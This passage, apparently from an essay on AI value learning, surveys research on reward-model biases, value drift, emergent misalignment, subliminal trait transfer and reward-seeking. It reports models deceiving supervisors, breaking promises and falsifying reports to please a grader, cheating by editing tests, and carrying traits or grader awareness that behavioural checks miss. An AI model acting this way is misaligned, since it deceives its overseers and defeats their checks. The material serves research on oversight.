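Human data still enters in two places. The assistant learns what a house usually looks like from plans of houses that people had built, and the simulated person it trains with is based partly on 18 recorded sessions with five players. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried simulated people made without recordings, which pursued the plan as efficiently as they could. These predicted real players' moves badly and produced the worst assistants. The assistant needed some outside information about how people turn their aims into actions, as Mindermann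 and Armstrong's theorem would suggest.

The design therefore uses human data mostly in the part that works out the aim. The trained weights separate the parts less cleanly, because a single network predicts the plan, the person's next move and the assistant's own best move. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training, the assistant did just as well, because the network had learned to reproduce the search's choices. Without the search, the assistant doesn't calculate expected rewards from the predicted plan, so replacing the output that predicts the plan wouldn't change what it builds.

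Distillation could have the same effect in recursive quantilization. Demski's scheme takes the value function from one QAS and the base distribution from another, but in the practical version one fast model produces both QASs. Any change that training makes to that model could therefore affect both the system's aims and its search.

### Values that come with the pretrained model

Nobody has built a layered value-learning scheme at scale, so the best evidence on whether a system's aims and competence mix comes from ordinary language models. Judging text requires understanding it, so to build a reward model, developers usually start with a pretrained language model and train it further on people's comparisons of texts.

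Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded each model's score for every token in its vocabulary. In earlier work with this method, two reward models came from the same developer and were trained on the same comparisons, but the one built on Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

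The pattern held across 54 versions of the question. Reward models from Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively high, while those from Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "friends". The original language models showed the same tendencies before any preference training. When Christian and colleagues compared Llama and Gemma models of many sizes, the difference between "Freedom" and "Love" nearly always grew with size.

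They then trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed for about the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In tests with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another collection, the two came close together only at roughly 100,000. At a dollar or more per human comparison, that would cost at least $100,000, and it reduced only one difference in values. Reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's pair of reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000, though that team's method was designed to preserve the original model's language abilities and may have preserved its leanings too.

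A town that kept its residents' comparisons but switched to a more competent language model might therefore change the system's aims by accident, because the pretrained model's leanings remain wherever the comparisons don't apply. The evidence is limited to one-word answers, and a reward model that scores "Freedom" above "Love" might rank two bridges in the same order as one that does the opposite. But a layered scheme that started from a language model would inherit such leanings at its first layer, before anyone had given feedback.

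### Which training stage sets values

Later training meant to make a model more useful can also change its values. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed Llama and Qwen models through the stages after pretraining. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had another language model classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

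The largest changes usually came when the models learned to follow instructions from examples. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular collections of examples, neither designed to teach political views. Training on WildChat, which contains real conversations with a chatbot, made a small Llama model 38 percentage points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, and nearly all of this change happened in the first 9 per cent of training. Training on Alpaca, which consists of generated tasks, raised the probability of neutral answers by only one point and of supportive answers by 15.

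Training on standard preference data then usually changed the models' stances much less, although one method raised supportive answers about climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in this data mostly took the same stance, so the data did little to shift the models' stances. They then generated pairs of answers that took opposite sides. When the preferred answers supported immigration, training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) raised the Llama model's supportive answers by 53 points, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) had no effect on them.

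PPO includes the KL penalty described earlier, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. The penalty can preserve the starting model's values along with its good behavior, so relying on staying close to an earlier model may also make that model's values harder to correct.

These results show that people can change a model's stances late in training if the data clearly conflicts with those stances and the method allows it. Bhatia and colleagues also showed that data intended to teach a general skill can affect values that nobody meant to train. They did not study pretraining or try to change a stance while holding every skill fixed.

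### Narrow lessons with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they trained models to write insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent.

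The researchers could partly reverse this without retraining. They had found a direction in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty, and they pushed the damaged model's activity in that direction. Its honesty score rose to between 75 and 79 per cent, above the original model's, and its rate of misaligned answers fell to between 21 and 24 per cent. Researchers can therefore locate and adjust some part of what people would call an aim in the network. But some answers were still misaligned, so the adjustment didn't isolate everything the narrow training had changed.

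Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to train a model on a narrow task without the broader damage. They tried different learning schedules on one such task and found no good run that learned it equally well but behaved better elsewhere. The damage was uneven, and the model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicted which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This gives developers some warning of where problems may appear, but it also suggests that the effect of new training depends on everything the model learned before.

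In a layered scheme, there is a risk that a correction on one subject could change conduct on others. Demski relies on lessons spreading between levels in much the same way, and emergent misalignment is the harmful version of this process. If a bridge-design system learned from examples to cut corners on foundations, it might also become less honest about costs. But the emergent misalignment experiments used deliberately bad data and don't show how often ordinary mistakes in human feedback would have such effects.

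### Changing what a model reads first

If pretraining influences a model's aims, developers can try to remove the text responsible. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment with models trained on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then 50 billion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The researchers used a list of blocked terms to remove discussion of AI from one model's training data. That model misbehaved less often than one trained on the unfiltered data.

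Adding text worked much better than removing it. When generated documents about AI systems behaving well made up about 1 per cent of the training material, misaligned behaviour fell sharply. Filtering has had some success for other purposes. Christian and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by O'Brien and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, in which filtering pretraining data reduced the risk from people who deliberately attack a model's safeguards.

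These experiments show that developers can influence a model's aims at the stage that supplies most of its competence. They also suggest that keeping value data out of that stage may be a mistake, since the most effective treatment added more of it. They don't test Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal, because even a model trained on no text about AI can learn a great deal about people from the novels, arguments and advice columns in its training data.

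### Traits that pass through generated data

Training a model only on filtered output from another model, such as numbers, may not break its connection with human data. In Cloud and colleagues' basic experiment, a "teacher" model with a fondness for cats continues lists of numbers. The researchers discard any answer that contains words and train a "student" model on the rest. When asked about its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than before. They called this effect subliminal learning.

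The effect is a reason to count a model's output as human-derived even after strict filtering. The numbers contain no visible reference to cats, but they do contain statistical traces of the model that produced them. Random programs like Bloem's don't have this problem, because no trained model produces their output.

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested whether a trait could survive being passed down a chain of models. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to a stack of layers. They trained three copies of a Qwen model to mention owls whenever they had to choose an animal. Each copy generated lists of numbers to train a student, which generated numbers for the next, and so on for ten generations. Every student started as a fresh copy of the original model. The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the first teachers mentioned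 them in every answer. Their students did so in 56 per cent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21 per cent.

The trait could also persist without showing in behaviour. The students had trained with Qwen's usual opening instructions, and when the researchers removed these, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls. Its internal activity was still shifted in the same direction as the owl-loving teachers'. The researchers then measured how the tenth generation's activity differed from the original model's and added this difference to the original. Even without the opening instructions, the original mentioned owls in 19 per cent of its answers. Inspectors who checked only each layer's behaviour could therefore approve a model that still carried the trait.

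Vo and colleagues studied one harmless trait in one kind of model, and chose two of their three chains because the teachers in them produced unusually many usable lists. Each model in their chains also only imitates its teacher, whereas a layered scheme uses a value function to select outputs. In a quantilizer with q = 0.1, a trait that appears in 1 per cent of the base distribution could appear in up to 10 per cent of the output if the value function scored it highly. Selection could also remove the trait if the value function detected it. The slow fading in this experiment is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in recursive quantilization.

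*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to think the effect is fragile. To save compute, LoRA fine-tunes a network by training a small addition to it and leaving the original weights unchanged. The effect was strongest when the addition was of moderate size, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one test, training on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves raised mentions of wolves from 9 to 50 per cent under the instructions used in training, but only to 13 per cent without them. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the same explanation applies.

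A model can even pick up a trait from another model's scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a small student model wrote lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge model that favoured one animal scored them. The student never saw anything the judge had written. The score measured only how probable each list was under the judge model, which is narrower than the ratings most developers use. In 17 of 46 versions, the student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7 per cent. When the judges favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of the students' answers took on those tendencies too.

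This matters for any scheme in which one model's value function trains the next, because the scores may pass on more than the intended aims. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from a different family of models, and Cloud and colleagues' number experiments mostly showed no transfer between different models either. Developers could therefore use unrelated models for neighbouring layers. Demski's practical scheme instead draws all the QASs in a round from one fast model, and even independent draws may share the same hidden preferences.

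### Aims that competence training creates

Unwanted influences can come from competence training itself, as well as from human text and other models. This training can give a model new aims even when an automatic test supplies the rewards. A model that learns to pass tests may learn to do the task, or it may learn to work out what the tester rewards. We can't tell these apart as long as the tester rewards the right thing.

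In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the process that scores the model's work. To measure reward-seeking, they trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies followed the style their grader supposedly preferred, the model was putting the grader's preferences ahead of its users'.

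The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when its preferences conflicted with those of users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed much less change, so the later versions hadn't simply become better at absorbing documents.

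A further test of the model's honesty required it to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finished tasks and leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often each version of the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
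|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version could keep its promise, and nearly always did when it expected the grader to reward that. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result. Højmark and colleagues also examined models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with rewards only for passing tests. These models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In one of them, beliefs about the grader shifted the choice of coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, up from 33 before that training. In another, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

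The tasks are short, and the trend over time comes from a single training run. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But the o3 run was supposed to teach capability, and it apparently also taught some versions whom to please. The results count against the idea that outcome feedback produces only competence, which people can later direct at any aim.

It remains unclear whether a system that had never learned from people would do the same. Reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues define it, requires a concept of a grader, and o3 could have learned that concept from human text. AlphaGo Zero had no concept of a grader. A general system trained on many tasks might form a similar concept by itself, because working out what earns a reward is useful in every task.

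Researchers altered the late version's behavior just by changing what it believed about the grader, so in one sense a reward-seeker's aims are very easy to change. But a town would want a different kind of separation, because its bridge-design system would follow the residents' wishes only while it expected someone to reward it for doing so. Nobody can say what it would do once it thought the checking had stopped, and training it to behave better might teach it only what graders currently like.

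Process feedback could help, because people could object to the reasoning as well as the result. In one example, the late version wrote that the grader would fail it if the tests failed, then decided to deceive its supervisor. An inspector in Demski's scheme could mark that step as bad. But models don't always write such thoughts down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where the written reasoning never mentioned it. Process feedback would also bring human judgement back into the training that supplies competence, so the human data would no longer be confined to the part that learns values.
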